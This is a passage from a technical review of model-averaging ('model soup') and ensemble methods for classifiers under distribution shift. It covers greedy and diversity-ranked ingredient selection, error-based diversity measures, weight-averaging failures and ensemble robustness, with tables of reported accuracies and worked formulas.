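This effect can't explain greedier search's choices, because greedier search selects the candidate that gives the most accurate average, and extra mistakes would not help a candidate get selected. Its early preference for diverse models is therefore better evidence that diversity helps.

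Euclidean distance explained the choices of greedier search at least as well as ratio-error did. Each of the first four models it added tended to rank high by distance, a clearer pattern than for ratio-error. After the fourth addition, the distances of the chosen models dropped steeply as the average moved towards the centre of the pool. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis conclude that choosing models that are far apart in the low-error basin can help as much as choosing models with different errors.

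This conclusion is limited to a pool with fairly mild hyperparameters, where distant models are less likely to be failed runs. The two measures also tended to rank the same models highly, although their rankings were not identical, so the experiment can't show that either has an independent effect.

The diversity-ranked search that used ratio-error built the averages with the highest mean pairwise diversity, but greedier search built more accurate ones from less diverse ingredients. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis take this as a sign that the benefit of diversity is limited and soon levels off. That may be right, but the two searches also have different stopping rules. Diversity-ranked search accepts a candidate that leaves accuracy unchanged even if the next on the list would have raised it by half a point. Greedier search always takes the larger gain, and that alone would probably make it more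 accurate, whatever the value of diversity.

The experiment's data would allow a more direct test of whether candidates that differ more from the starting model generally help more. In its first round, greedier search measures the gain from each of 39 candidates, so across 40 pools both the gain and the difference from the starting model are known for 1,560 candidates. Correlating the two would provide this test, and adding each candidate's own accuracy to the analysis would separate the effect of diversity from that of low accuracy. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis report where the winning candidate ranked, but not the relationship across all candidates.

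### A claim that greedy search favours diversity

Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2025), in *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images*, came to the opposite view of greedy search, describing averaged models as the product of a "diversity-aware" selection process. They fine-tuned CoAtNet, a network that combines two common image-processing designs, on 7,406 web images of 17 cultural practices from the Mekong Delta, including mat weaving, bull racing and a floating market. They then averaged snapshots from a single training run.

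The pool consisted of the eight best snapshots by each of three validation measures, with some snapshots appearing more than once. On 749 test images, the larger network reached these accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best single snapshot | 71.43 | 535 |
| Greedy search | 72.23 | 541 |
| Uniform average | 72.36 | 542 |

Greedy search and the uniform average differ by one image, and both beat the best single snapshot by six or seven images. Tran and colleagues chose that snapshot by its test results, which gave it an advantage over the averages. Even so, the differences are too small to show which method is better.

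The claim about diversity is based on a map that places each model according to its predictions on the validation images. The individual models are spread across the map, while the greedy average, the uniform average and a prediction ensemble lie near the centre. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence that greedy search and uniform averaging combine complementary models, while the ensemble combines redundant ones.

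The ensemble's central position on the map does not mean its members were redundant, because any average of scattered models is likely to lie near their centre. The two weight averages are in the centre as well. A uniform average uses every snapshot in its pool, so the spread of its ingredients reflects only which snapshots were saved. The greedy search never measures how much the snapshots differ. It starts with the best snapshot and tries the others in stored order, keeping each one that doesn't lower validation accuracy.

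Showing that greedy search favours diversity would require comparing the models it selects with random sets of the same size. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis made a comparison of this kind and found that greedy search chose unusually similar models. Their pools came from separate training runs, so the result might differ for snapshots, but Tran and colleagues offer no comparison that would show whether it does.

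The distances on their map also mix disagreement with uncertainty. For predicted probabilities $p$ and $q$, they use the sum of the cross-entropies in both directions, which equals

$$H(p) + H(q) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty, or entropy, of a prediction. The first two terms remain even when the predictions are identical. With two categories, two models that both give each category 50% are 1.39 apart on this scale. Two models that give the first category 99% and 90% are only 0.60 apart, although their predictions differ. A wide spread on the map may therefore partly reflect unsure models rather than diverse ones.

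### Errors corrected and errors introduced

A diverse ingredient is useful only if the new average reproduces its correct answers more often than its mistakes. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis examined this by sorting images into four groups, based on whether the current average and the new ingredient each classified them correctly, and measuring how often the new average was right in each group.

The groups determine the change in accuracy exactly. Let $n$ be the number of images in a group. Its first subscript shows whether the current average is right (r) or wrong (w), and its second shows the same for the ingredient. The number of correctly classified images changes by

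$$n_{wr}\,g_{wr} + n_{ww}\,g_{ww} - n_{rw}\,l_{rw} - n_{rr}\,l_{rr},$$

where $g$ is the share of a group that the new average gains and $l$ is the share that it loses.

The first term counts the average's mistakes that the ingredient helps to correct. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis found that, on the held-out domain, selecting for diversity made such a correction about 10% more likely at the second and third additions. Greedier search did even better in its early steps, on both familiar and shifted data. A new ingredient has the most influence at this stage because it makes up a third or a quarter of the average.

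Diversity also seemed to help in two other groups. Up to about the fourth addition, greedy search was significantly more likely than greedier search to pick up a new mistake from the ingredient. The search ranked by ratio-error mostly did better than greedy search here, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Where the current average and the ingredient were both wrong, greedier search and the ranked searches were less likely than greedy search to leave the mistake in place. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis saw no clear pattern where both were right.

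Combining two models that are both wrong about an image can give the right answer. Suppose the image shows a mug. The current average gives "lamp" a probability of 50%, "mug" 40% and "bucket" 10%. The ingredient gives "bucket" 50%, "mug" 40% and "lamp" 10%. Averaging the two predictions puts "mug" first with 40%, ahead of 30% for each of the others. Averaging the weights will often have a similar effect if the models are close enough. Ratio-error counts this image as a shared error, so it misses a kind of diversity that can be useful.

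The 10% figure does not translate directly into accuracy. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 images, the ingredient is right on 80 that the average gets wrong, and the new average normally corrects half of those. If "10% more likely" means a relative increase, the new average corrects 44 instead of 40, which adds 0.4 points of accuracy. If it means ten percentage points, the new average corrects 48, which adds 0.8 points. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis do not specify which they mean.

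Either gain could disappear if the more diverse ingredient also makes more mistakes. If it is wrong on 80 more of the images that the average gets right, and one in ten of these mistakes carries over to the new average, the new average loses eight images. Counting the images gained and lost in every group would show the net effect, but the published graphs show only the probabilities within groups.

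These graphs are most informative in the first few steps and hard to interpret after that. When greedier search stops, the comparison keeps using the probability from its last addition. The other searches keep adding ingredients, but each new one has a smaller share of the average, so it can do less to correct an error. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis point out that this explains much of the decline in the other searches after the fifth addition.

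### Order or second chances?

Greedy search and diversity-ranked search differ in two ways. They try candidates in a different order, and only diversity-ranked search gives a rejected candidate another chance. To separate the effects, an experiment would need at least four versions:

| Order of trial | Rejected models discarded | Rejected models tried again |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate first | Greedy search | Not tested |
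| Most different first | Not tested | Diversity-ranked search |

Retrying rejected models can improve a greedy search without any measure of diversity. In the earlier example of three models, greedy search rejects the second-best model, adds the third and ends at 80.4%. If it then retried the second-best model, it would average all three and reach 81%, while still trying candidates in order of accuracy.

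Unlike greedy search, a search with second chances stops only when no remaining model could join the average without lowering validation accuracy.

Not ranking models by accuracy may also help by itself. When Wortsman and colleagues tried models in random order, greedy search did slightly better on shifted data than when it tried them in order of accuracy. A random order in which rejected models can be tried again would therefore be a useful control for diversity-ranked search. If it performed equally well, measuring diversity would bring no benefit.

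This control is more important because the accuracy of the two ranked searches followed a similar course, even though one ranked candidates by their errors and the other by their weights. Either both rankings favor useful models, perhaps because they often favor the same ones, or the features the two searches share matter more than the ranking.

The number of ingredients is another possible explanation. Diversity-ranked search gives models second chances to join, so it may end with a larger set than greedy search. Larger sets seem to do well on OfficeHome even without selection for diversity. Ramé and colleagues found that a uniform average of 20 models beat greedy search there by about half a point. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis did not include a uniform average of their 40 models. That average needs no acceptance tests, so a search that can't beat it on shifted data has little practical value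 in this setting.

A fair follow-up would run all the versions on the same pools, report how many models each one kept, and compare them with the uniform average and with averages of random sets of the same size. It would also need datasets other than OfficeHome, such as Terra Incognita and DomainNet, where bad runs weakened the uniform average in the earlier experiments. A search that tries the most unusual models first would reach these runs early, and its acceptance test would have to reject them.

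### Related tests in 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between greedy and diversity-ranked search. The closest work, *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026), tests almost the opposite of diversity ranking by selecting models whose fine-tuning updates point in similar directions. It uses 70 of the CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues released.

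Their search starts with the model that has the highest accuracy on ordinary data. It then adds a candidate with update $\tau_i$ if its mean cosine with the updates of the current ingredients is high enough:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\cos(\tau_i, \tau_j) \geq \delta.$$

The cosine is an average over the network's layers, and the experimenter sets the threshold $\delta$. After the first model, the search uses no validation data. Its accuracy was comparable to that of greedy search on ImageNet and the five shifted sets.

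This does not necessarily contradict the OfficeHome results. Learning rates in the CLIP pool differ by up to a factor of 100, so models with unusual updates are more likely to be bad runs, and filtering them out has much the same effect as a validation test. The OfficeHome pool used a narrower range of hyperparameters, so its unusual models were more likely to be good. The two studies also use different measures. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update, so a model could pass the similarity filter and still rank high in a search by Euclidean distance.

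Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also merged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 models with Model Stock, a method that moves an average towards the pretrained weights when two updates point in different directions. Many pairs did worse than their better member on both ordinary and shifted data. A smaller group of pairs, which they describe as well aligned, improved on both. They illustrate the difference in alignment with one randomly chosen pair from each group.

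Model Stock is a poor test of whether dissimilar models average well, because its formula gives the pretrained model more weight when the fine-tuned models are less similar. For two models with a cosine of 0.2, the fine-tuned average gets only a third of the weight and the pretrained model gets the rest. The pretrained CLIP model is much less accurate on ImageNet than its fine-tuned copies, so a dissimilar pair could score badly there even if a plain average of the two would have worked.

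The order of the models can also matter in methods that change the averaging step. A plain average of A, B and D is the same whichever model comes first, so order affects greedy search only through its acceptance decisions. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (Lee and Ngo, 2025) showed that a plain average is equivalent to a series of optimisation steps, one towards each model, with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With other step sizes, or with optimisers that adapt to earlier steps, the order changes the final weights directly. Lee and Ngo selected the models that were most accurate on held-out data and found that shuffling them and making several passes improved the result. They did not test an order based on how much the models differed.

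Ghyselincks, Mackenzie and Shelhamer (2026), in *When is Model Souping Tasty?*, give a reason to doubt that the most different candidate should always come first. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and saved a copy at each of 26 points during training. They finished training each copy four times, once with each of four optimiser settings, and averaged all 5,356 pairs of the resulting 104 models.

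The KL divergence between two models' predictions helped predict how well their average would do. Pairs with intermediate divergence gave the best results, since those with very high divergence averaged badly and those with very low divergence had little to gain. Copies of a model that separated late in training were more likely to average successfully, but if they separated too late, they were so similar that averaging helped little.

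If fine-tuned models follow the same pattern, the best order in which to test them depends on the pool. When the models are all similar, the most different candidate may be near the ideal level of difference. But if the pool includes distant outliers, diversity-ranked search would start with the models most likely to fail and use many tests to reject them. It could start with moderately different candidates instead, but it would need a way to estimate the right level of difference for each pool.

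## When does diversity among averaged models go with higher accuracy on shifted data?

Under covariate shift, averaging tends to give a larger accuracy gain over the individual models when those models are dissimilar, as long as their weights can still be averaged successfully. Most of the direct evidence comes from Ramé and colleagues. In their 2022 experiments, the benefit disappeared when the models started from different final layers, when their hyperparameters varied too widely, or when the shift changed the relation between inputs and labels.

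### Diversity and gain on OfficeHome

Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested them on art. They formed sets of two to nine models. Some sets contained snapshots taken every 50 batches during a single training run, and others contained models from separate runs. For each set they measured average pairwise ratio-error on the art images, along with the gain

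$$G = \text{Acc}(\theta_S) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{Acc}(\theta_m),$$

which is the averaged model's accuracy minus the mean accuracy of its $M$ ingredients.

Sets with higher ratio-error had larger gains, and the relationship became steeper as $M$ grew. With nine models, the gain rose by 0.297 per unit of ratio-error. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the gains implies, an extra 0.1 of ratio-error went with about three more percentage points of gain. For feature diversity, measured by $1-\text{CKA}$, the slope was 0.179, but the two slopes can't be compared because the scales differ. PACS showed the same pattern, again with art as the hidden domain.

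The steeper slope for larger sets fits the error decomposition, which multiplies the benefit of low covariance by $(M-1)/M$ for an average of $M$ models. That factor is 0.50 for two models and 0.89 for nine, so the same diversity should help about 1.8 times as much in the larger average.

A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better averaged model, however. Suppose two ingredients have the same error rate $e$ and a ratio-error of $d$. On images that only one of them gets wrong, the average is right a share $r$ of the time. If it also copies all their shared successes and shared errors, its gain is

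$$G = (2r-1)\,e\,\frac{d}{d+2}.$$

When $r$ is above one half, the gain rises with diversity, but it also rises with the error rate. With $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.6$, two models that are each 63% accurate gain 2.1 points and reach 65.1%, while two models each 55% accurate gain 2.6 points but reach only 57.6%. A weak ingredient's own mistakes also raise ratio-error directly. Gain and diversity can therefore rise together while the averaged model gets worse. The mild hyperparameters in this experiment limited differences in quality between runs, but the effect could still occur.

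Part of the slope may also come from pooling sets of models from separate runs with sets of snapshots. If models from separate runs are both more diverse and better to average, the pooled data would slope upward even if diversity made no difference within either group. The search of Rojas and Alvarez-Melis chooses only among separate runs, so it depends on how diversity relates to accuracy within that group.

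The result is also hard to use for choosing which models to average, because Ramé and colleagues measured ratio-error on labelled art images, which DomainBed's rules keep hidden during selection.

### Separate runs and mixed objectives

Changing how the models are trained is a better test than a correlation, because the experimenter controls the source of diversity. Ramé and colleagues compared 60 snapshots from one good run with 60 models from separate runs. They ranked each group by validation accuracy and averaged the top $M$ models, for every $M$ from 1 to 60. The top models of the two groups did equally well on art. Both averages improved as $M$ grew, but the average of separate runs gradually became more accurate than the average of snapshots. Models from separate runs also had higher ratio-error.

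This advantage varies widely between domains. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a uniform average of snapshots from one run and a uniform average of 20 separate runs, both with a randomly initialized final layer.

| Hidden domain | Snapshots from one run | Separate runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 65.0 | 67.3 | +2.3 |
| Clip art | 57.9 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| Product pictures | 78.5 | 79.0 | +0.5 |
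| Photographs | 79.7 | 79.9 | +0.2 |

Most of the advantage of separate runs over snapshots on OfficeHome comes from art, the domain in which Ramé and colleagues measured diversity. Separate runs did worse than snapshots by 1.0 point on Terra Incognita and by 0.3 on DomainNet. Mean accuracy over all five DomainBed datasets was 66.8% for separate runs and 66.6% for snapshots. Linear probing widened the difference to half a point (67.6% against 67.1%). So separate runs are usually worth averaging, but they help less elsewhere than they do on art.

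Ramé and colleagues increased diversity further by mixing training objectives. Besides ordinary training, they used Interdomain Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and Coral, which encourages the network's features to have similar statistics in every domain. These are the accuracies on art:

| Training objective | Single model | Average of 20 | Average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
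| Ordinary | 62.9 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Interdomain Mixup | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| Coral | 64.4 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary and Mixup | – | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary and Coral | – | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| All three | – | 68.4 | 69.1 |

Mixing all three objectives raised the accuracy of a 20-model average from 67.3% to 68.4%. But Mixup alone reached 67.8%, so some of the increase probably comes from using better objectives. Mixing added 0.6 points over the best single objective for 20 models and 0.7 for 60. The 0.6-point gain is uncertain because accuracy for 20 models varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points between data divisions. Still, accuracy improved at both sizes, and pairs of runs with different objectives were more diverse, especially in their features.

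Differences in training data may also help. The 60 models came from three different divisions of the data into training and validation sets, while each average of 20 used only one division. Ramé and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy of the 60-model averages mainly to the larger number of models. But in their formula, going from 20 to 60 models raises $(M-1)/M$ only from 0.95 to 0.98, which would increase a five-point gain by less than 0.2 points. Accuracy on OfficeHome rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This comparison is rough because the formula describes squared error, not accuracy, but the different training data may account for much of the improvement.

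Wortsman and colleagues varied the training data much more. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on six datasets, including cars, food, textures and ImageNet, and averaged the resulting models with the pretrained one. They kept the final layer fixed, using the classifier that CLIP builds from the category names. The averaged model was 6.4 points more accurate than pretrained CLIP on CIFAR-100, from which they used no labelled training images. Accuracy depended heavily on which models they included. The experiment doesn't isolate diversity, because training on some of the six datasets may simply have given the models skills that are useful on CIFAR-100.

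### When the weights no longer average

Some changes that make models more diverse also make their weights unsuitable for averaging. Ramé and colleagues tested this on art by giving the final layers different random starts, or by widening the range of hyperparameters. They then compared the averaged model with a prediction ensemble of the same models:

| Starting layer | Hyperparameters | Average of 20 | Ensemble of 20 | Average of 60 | Ensemble of 60 |
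|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Different | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

With different starting layers, the ensemble of 20 gained 1.4 points and the averaged model lost 2.3. Different random starting values shouldn't change the average accuracy of individual models much, so the ensemble's improvement is good evidence that diversity can raise final accuracy as well as the gain over the ingredients, although the averaged model can't benefit from this extra diversity.

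The final layer holds under 1% of the network's weights, but different starts there have a large effect because it multiplies the features computed by all the earlier layers. Let models $A$ and $B$ have final layers $W_A$ and $W_B$ and features $h_A$ and $h_B$. If averaging the earlier layers also averages the features, the outputs of the two combinations differ by

$$f_{\text{average}} - f_{\text{ensemble}} = -\frac{1}{4}(W_A - W_B)(h_A - h_B).$$

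Final layers that share a start stay similar, so the product is small. If they start from different random values, they differ from the beginning, and fine-tuning adapts each network's features to its own final layer. In the toy network described earlier, both differences have size 3 and opposite signs, so the formula gives 9/4 = 2.25, which equals that network's gap.

Extreme hyperparameters lowered accuracy more. The mild range allowed learning rates up to 0.00005, while the extreme range went up to about 0.0003 and also varied batch size and weight decay more widely. The ensemble of 20 lost 1.8 points, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to worse individual models. The averaged model lost 10.7 points and scored well below the 62.9% accuracy of a single ordinary model.

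In pairs of models trained with different learning rates, predictions were more diverse the further apart the rates were. But when the rates were too different, the averaged model no longer performed like the ensemble.

Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation that helps explain this trade-off. Let $\alpha$ be the second model's share of a two-model average, and $\mathcal{L}$ the cross-entropy loss. Then

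$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{average}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ensemble}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{average}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{Var}[\Delta f_Y(x)]\right).$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two models' raw scores, and $\beta$ is a constant that adjusts the models' confidence. The variance is over the categories $Y$, weighted by the averaged model's probabilities. The first term favours the averaged model if the loss is convex between the two sets of weights. The second term always favours the ensemble, and it grows as the models' scores become more different, unless the averaged model is very confident.

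Diversity in the models' scores can lower the ensemble's loss while making that loss harder for the averaged model to match. Wortsman and colleagues approximated the difference between the two losses. In their experiments with CLIP, the approximation correlated strongly with the actual difference once they excluded models trained with a learning rate of 0.0001. Those models lay far from the pretrained weights, where the approximation is less accurate.

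More recent experiments confirm that starting from the same pretrained model matters. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from averaging fine-tuned models that differed in a single hyperparameter. Averaging across different pretrained models almost always reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing, and accuracy was never above 1%. Plain weight averaging therefore can't use different pretraining as a source of diversity.

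### Concept shift

On Colored MNIST, neither averaged models nor prediction ensembles help. Each image has one of two labels, and the dataset has three domains with different links between colour and label. In two of them, which Ramé and colleagues label +90% and +80%, colour points to the correct label most of the time. In the third, labelled −90%, it usually points to the wrong one. They hid each domain in turn and selected models using data from the other two:

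| Method | +90% | +80% | −90% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
| Greedy search | 71.3 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.4 |
| Uniform average of 20 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 |

On the reversed domain, every method is right about 10% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models have learned to rely on colour, so they make the same mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 90% of images, they must both be wrong on at least 80%, which limits their ratio-error to 0.25 and leaves little useful diversity for a search to find.

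The ensemble's failure shows that averaging the weights isn't the main problem, though it may have done some extra harm. On the +90% domain, the uniform average trails the single model by 2.4 points, while the ensemble trails it by only 0.5. Ramé and colleagues used a small image network designed for digits instead of a pretrained ResNet-50, so the runs didn't share a long pretraining.

On the reversed domain, selecting models with data from the hidden domain raised the single model's accuracy to 21.5%. Invariant risk minimization, a training method designed to ignore cues that change between domains, reached 58.5%. The uniform average stayed at 10.6% because it includes every run, so the new data affects only which point is taken from each. Invariant risk minimization also scored only about 10% when selection used the training domains, so it too needed data from the new domain.

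Colored MNIST is an extreme case because the misleading cue is stronger than the correct one. On datasets that mix both kinds of shift, averaging could still reduce the part of the error that differs between models.

### Angles and the pretrained model

Wortsman and colleagues compared CLIP models by their weights as well as by their predictions. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 with different random seeds, learning rates and image alterations. For each pair of models, they measured the angle between the fine-tuning updates and how much the averaged model's accuracy exceeded the pair's mean accuracy. Larger angles went with larger gains, and changing any of these settings could increase the angle.

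This finding has the same weakness as the OfficeHome correlation, since the gain over the mean can be larger even when the averaged model is no better. The accuracy measure also combined ImageNet with its five shifted variants, so it doesn't show whether the relationship was stronger on shifted data. The comparison included only learning rates below 0.0001, because higher rates could create a barrier between the models.

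That restriction may explain why Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did well with the opposite rule, which selected models with similar updates, since their pool included models trained at high learning rates. A wide angle between updates seems to help when all the models are sound, but in a mixed pool it seems to signal that a model may be poor.

Another experiment compared averages with the best single model rather than with the ingredients' mean performance. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the two models at the ends of a range of settings, such as image alterations from minimal to strong. In most cases, this average beat every individual model in the range. Ranges that began at a learning rate of 0.0001 were a notable exception, because that rate was too high for this fine-tuning and left a high error barrier between the two models. Deliberately choosing different settings can therefore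 produce a better model than careful tuning, though this test used ImageNet and didn't include shifted data.

The pretrained model can also be a valuable ingredient. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning, by matching them to written category names, and this is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning usually makes it more accurate on ImageNet and less accurate on shifted data. With a larger version, CLIP ViT-L/14, an equal average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights is better than either on both:

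| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Equal average | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model's gain over the mean ingredient can be misleading. That gain is similar on ImageNet (5.4 points) and the shifted sets (about 6), but the gain over the better ingredient on each test is only 0.6 points on ImageNet and 3.6 on the shifted sets.

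Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models helps because each tends to be more confident on the data it handles better. This is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, since averaging the weights is then identical to averaging the raw scores. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model usually has the larger gap between its top two scores, so when the models disagree, the average tends to match the fine-tuned model's prediction. On shifted data, the pretrained model is more confident, and the average matches its prediction more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

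Diverse predictions alone don't guarantee an improvement, even with these models. When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, an equal average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models raises accuracy on the shifted sets from the pretrained model's 73.4% to 75.9%. On ImageNet, the average scores 83.7%, below the fine-tuned model's 85.2%. The two models make different errors on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but on ImageNet the pretrained model is too inaccurate for an equal average to help.

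The pretrained model's advantage may partly reflect its pretraining data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) questions whether current tests of CLIP are difficult enough, because that data may already contain images from the test domains. If it included many sketches, for example, averaging with the pretrained model recovers knowledge of sketches that fine-tuning had weakened. The same average might help less with kinds of images that neither model was trained on.

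### Models that differ only in their random seed

Different random seeds are the simplest source of diversity, but Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) found little benefit from averaging models that differed only in seed. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, they fine-tuned Laya, a small language model that answers multiple-choice questions in a single pass. They trained four copies on the same 2,818 computer-generated examples, changing only the seed. They also trained three copies with a second recipe, which added examples with rewritten names for the answer options.

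On 743 held-out English questions, averages had these gains over their ingredients, in percentage points:

| Recipe | Models averaged | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 to +0.9 |
| Plain | 3 | +0.8 | 0.0 to +1.6 |
| Plain | 4 | +0.3 | −0.6 to +1.3 |
| Rewritten option names | 2 | +1.1 | +0.6 to +1.7 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that averaging models trained with different seeds has no downside but brings no measurable improvement. This fits the results for pairs and for all four models of the plain recipe, but the second recipe did improve measurably. The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The single models were already about 92% accurate, and a difference of 0.4 points is only three of the 743 questions.

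Two plain models with different seeds gave different answers in 9.5% of test decisions. If one of them had been right every time they disagreed, and the average had always followed it, the average would have gained 4.75 points over the pair's mean accuracy. The observed gain was far smaller, which again shows that disagreement is useful only if the average tends to keep the right answers.

These questions came from the same source as the training data, so they provide little evidence about shifted data. On 322 questions in other languages, averaging pairs of models gained 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.8. This was a milder shift because some training examples were not in English. Khan and colleagues also averaged four models that each had different extra training data. On public benchmark questions and on customer messages that mixed languages, this average stayed within 2.6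 points of the plain model.

A small gain on familiar data can come with a larger gain on shifted data. When Jang and colleagues averaged two CLIP models fine-tuned with different seeds, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on ImageNet, about as much as for the plain Laya pairs, but by 1.4 points on the shifted sets. A half-point gain is much easier to detect with ImageNet's 50,000 test images than with 743 questions.

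Pretraining also affects how much it helps to combine models that differ only in seed. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two networks of the same design five times each, changing only the seed. One was CLIP, and the other was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger, more varied version of ImageNet. CLIP benefited more from both weight averaging and ensembling. The OfficeHome results come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, so the link they show between diversity and gain may be stronger or weaker in models with broader pretraining.

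## Does prediction diversity make prediction ensembles more robust?

A prediction ensemble usually classifies shifted data more accurately than its individual members, which is possible only if the members sometimes disagree. But a single larger network might be equally robust, and increasing disagreement might reduce accuracy overall. Ensembles allow stronger tests of diversity than averaged models because their members don't have to share a low-error basin or even an architecture.

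### Ensembles and single networks of equal accuracy

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks that are equally accurate on ordinary data. Networks that do better on ordinary data usually do better on shifted data too, so an ensemble that beats its members on both may only be following the usual pattern. Abe and colleagues therefore looked for effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

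$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}} - g(\text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

Here $g$ is the trend among single networks. Suppose single networks that score 94% on ordinary data typically score 86% on shifted data, and four weaker networks form an ensemble with those same two scores. The ensemble beats its members on both tests, but its effective robustness is zero because it only matches the trend $g$.

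The comparison used more than 200 existing image classifiers and others that Abe and colleagues trained, and most ensembles combined four networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the shifted data included CIFAR-10.1 (a re-creation of the original test set) and CINIC-10 (which has the same ten categories but takes images from ImageNet). For networks trained on ImageNet, the shifted data included ImageNetV2. Both groups were also tested on images with artificial blur, fog or noise.

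The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, error on ordinary data explained more than 99% of the variation in error on shifted data for both single networks and ensembles. Between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, it explained 88% for single networks and 85% for ensembles, so a small advantage for ensembles could more easily have gone unnoticed. Two measures that take confidence into account gave the same result. The main exception was a common calibration measure, on which ensembles showed some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 but not on the other datasets.

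In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks scored 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1. A single wider network scored almost the same, at 94.28% and 86.26%. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 on individual images were also similar, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary data and 0.76 on shifted data.

Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles that mixed architectures. They sorted the networks into groups of similar accuracy and formed ensembles by drawing four at random from each group. These ensembles had more varied members, but they too showed no effective robustness.

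Members of an ensemble do disagree more on shifted data. To find out why, Abe and colleagues split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. If a network gives category $c$ the probability $p(c)$, its uncertainty is

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p(c)^2,$$

which is zero when it puts all its probability on one category. The ensemble's uncertainty is then exactly

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \text{diversity},$$

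where diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the categories. For example, two networks might give "chair" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, with "table" as the only alternative. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.30. The diversity is 0.02, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.32.

Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the networks in an ensemble were equally unsure on average, and found nearly the same diversity in both. In most cases the difference was a few percent or not statistically significant. Diversity therefore rises under shift mainly because the individual networks become less sure.

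Results from Abe and colleagues qualify the theory that Ramé and colleagues used for averaged models, which treats networks as a Gaussian process. In a small demonstration by Abe and colleagues, a Gaussian process showed extra variance on unfamiliar inputs, even after they accounted for the other source of uncertainty. Ensembles of real networks did not show this extra variance. Their overall disagreement still rose under shift, as the theory predicts, but it added little information about unfamiliarity beyond the members' own uncertainty.

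Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve on a single network, since it isn't always easy to train one network that performs as well as an ensemble. Their conclusion also depends on a stable trend between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. That trend is much weaker among the 72 fine-tuned CLIP models of Wortsman and colleagues. Ensembles of such models could have or lack effective robustness for reasons that Abe and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover.

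### Members trained in different ways

An ensemble can lack effective robustness and still benefit from diversity, if diversity raises its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) paired a ResNet-50 that scored 76.5% on ImageNet with other models to see how much diversity helps when the members are equally accurate. Their main comparison included only models with accuracy between 74% and 78%. The table shows results for some of the pairs, in percent.

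| Second model | Main difference from the first | Its accuracy | Images only one gets right | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random starting weights | 76.20 | 8.50 | 77.31 |
| ResNet-50 | Learning rate and weight decay | 75.71 | 10.11 | 77.53 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.88 | 11.36 | 78.65 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 75.60 | 12.77 | 78.35 |
| CLIP-S | Objective and training data | 75.67 | 16.87 | 80.42 |
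| ALIGN | Objective and training data | 75.50 | 22.95 | 83.42 |

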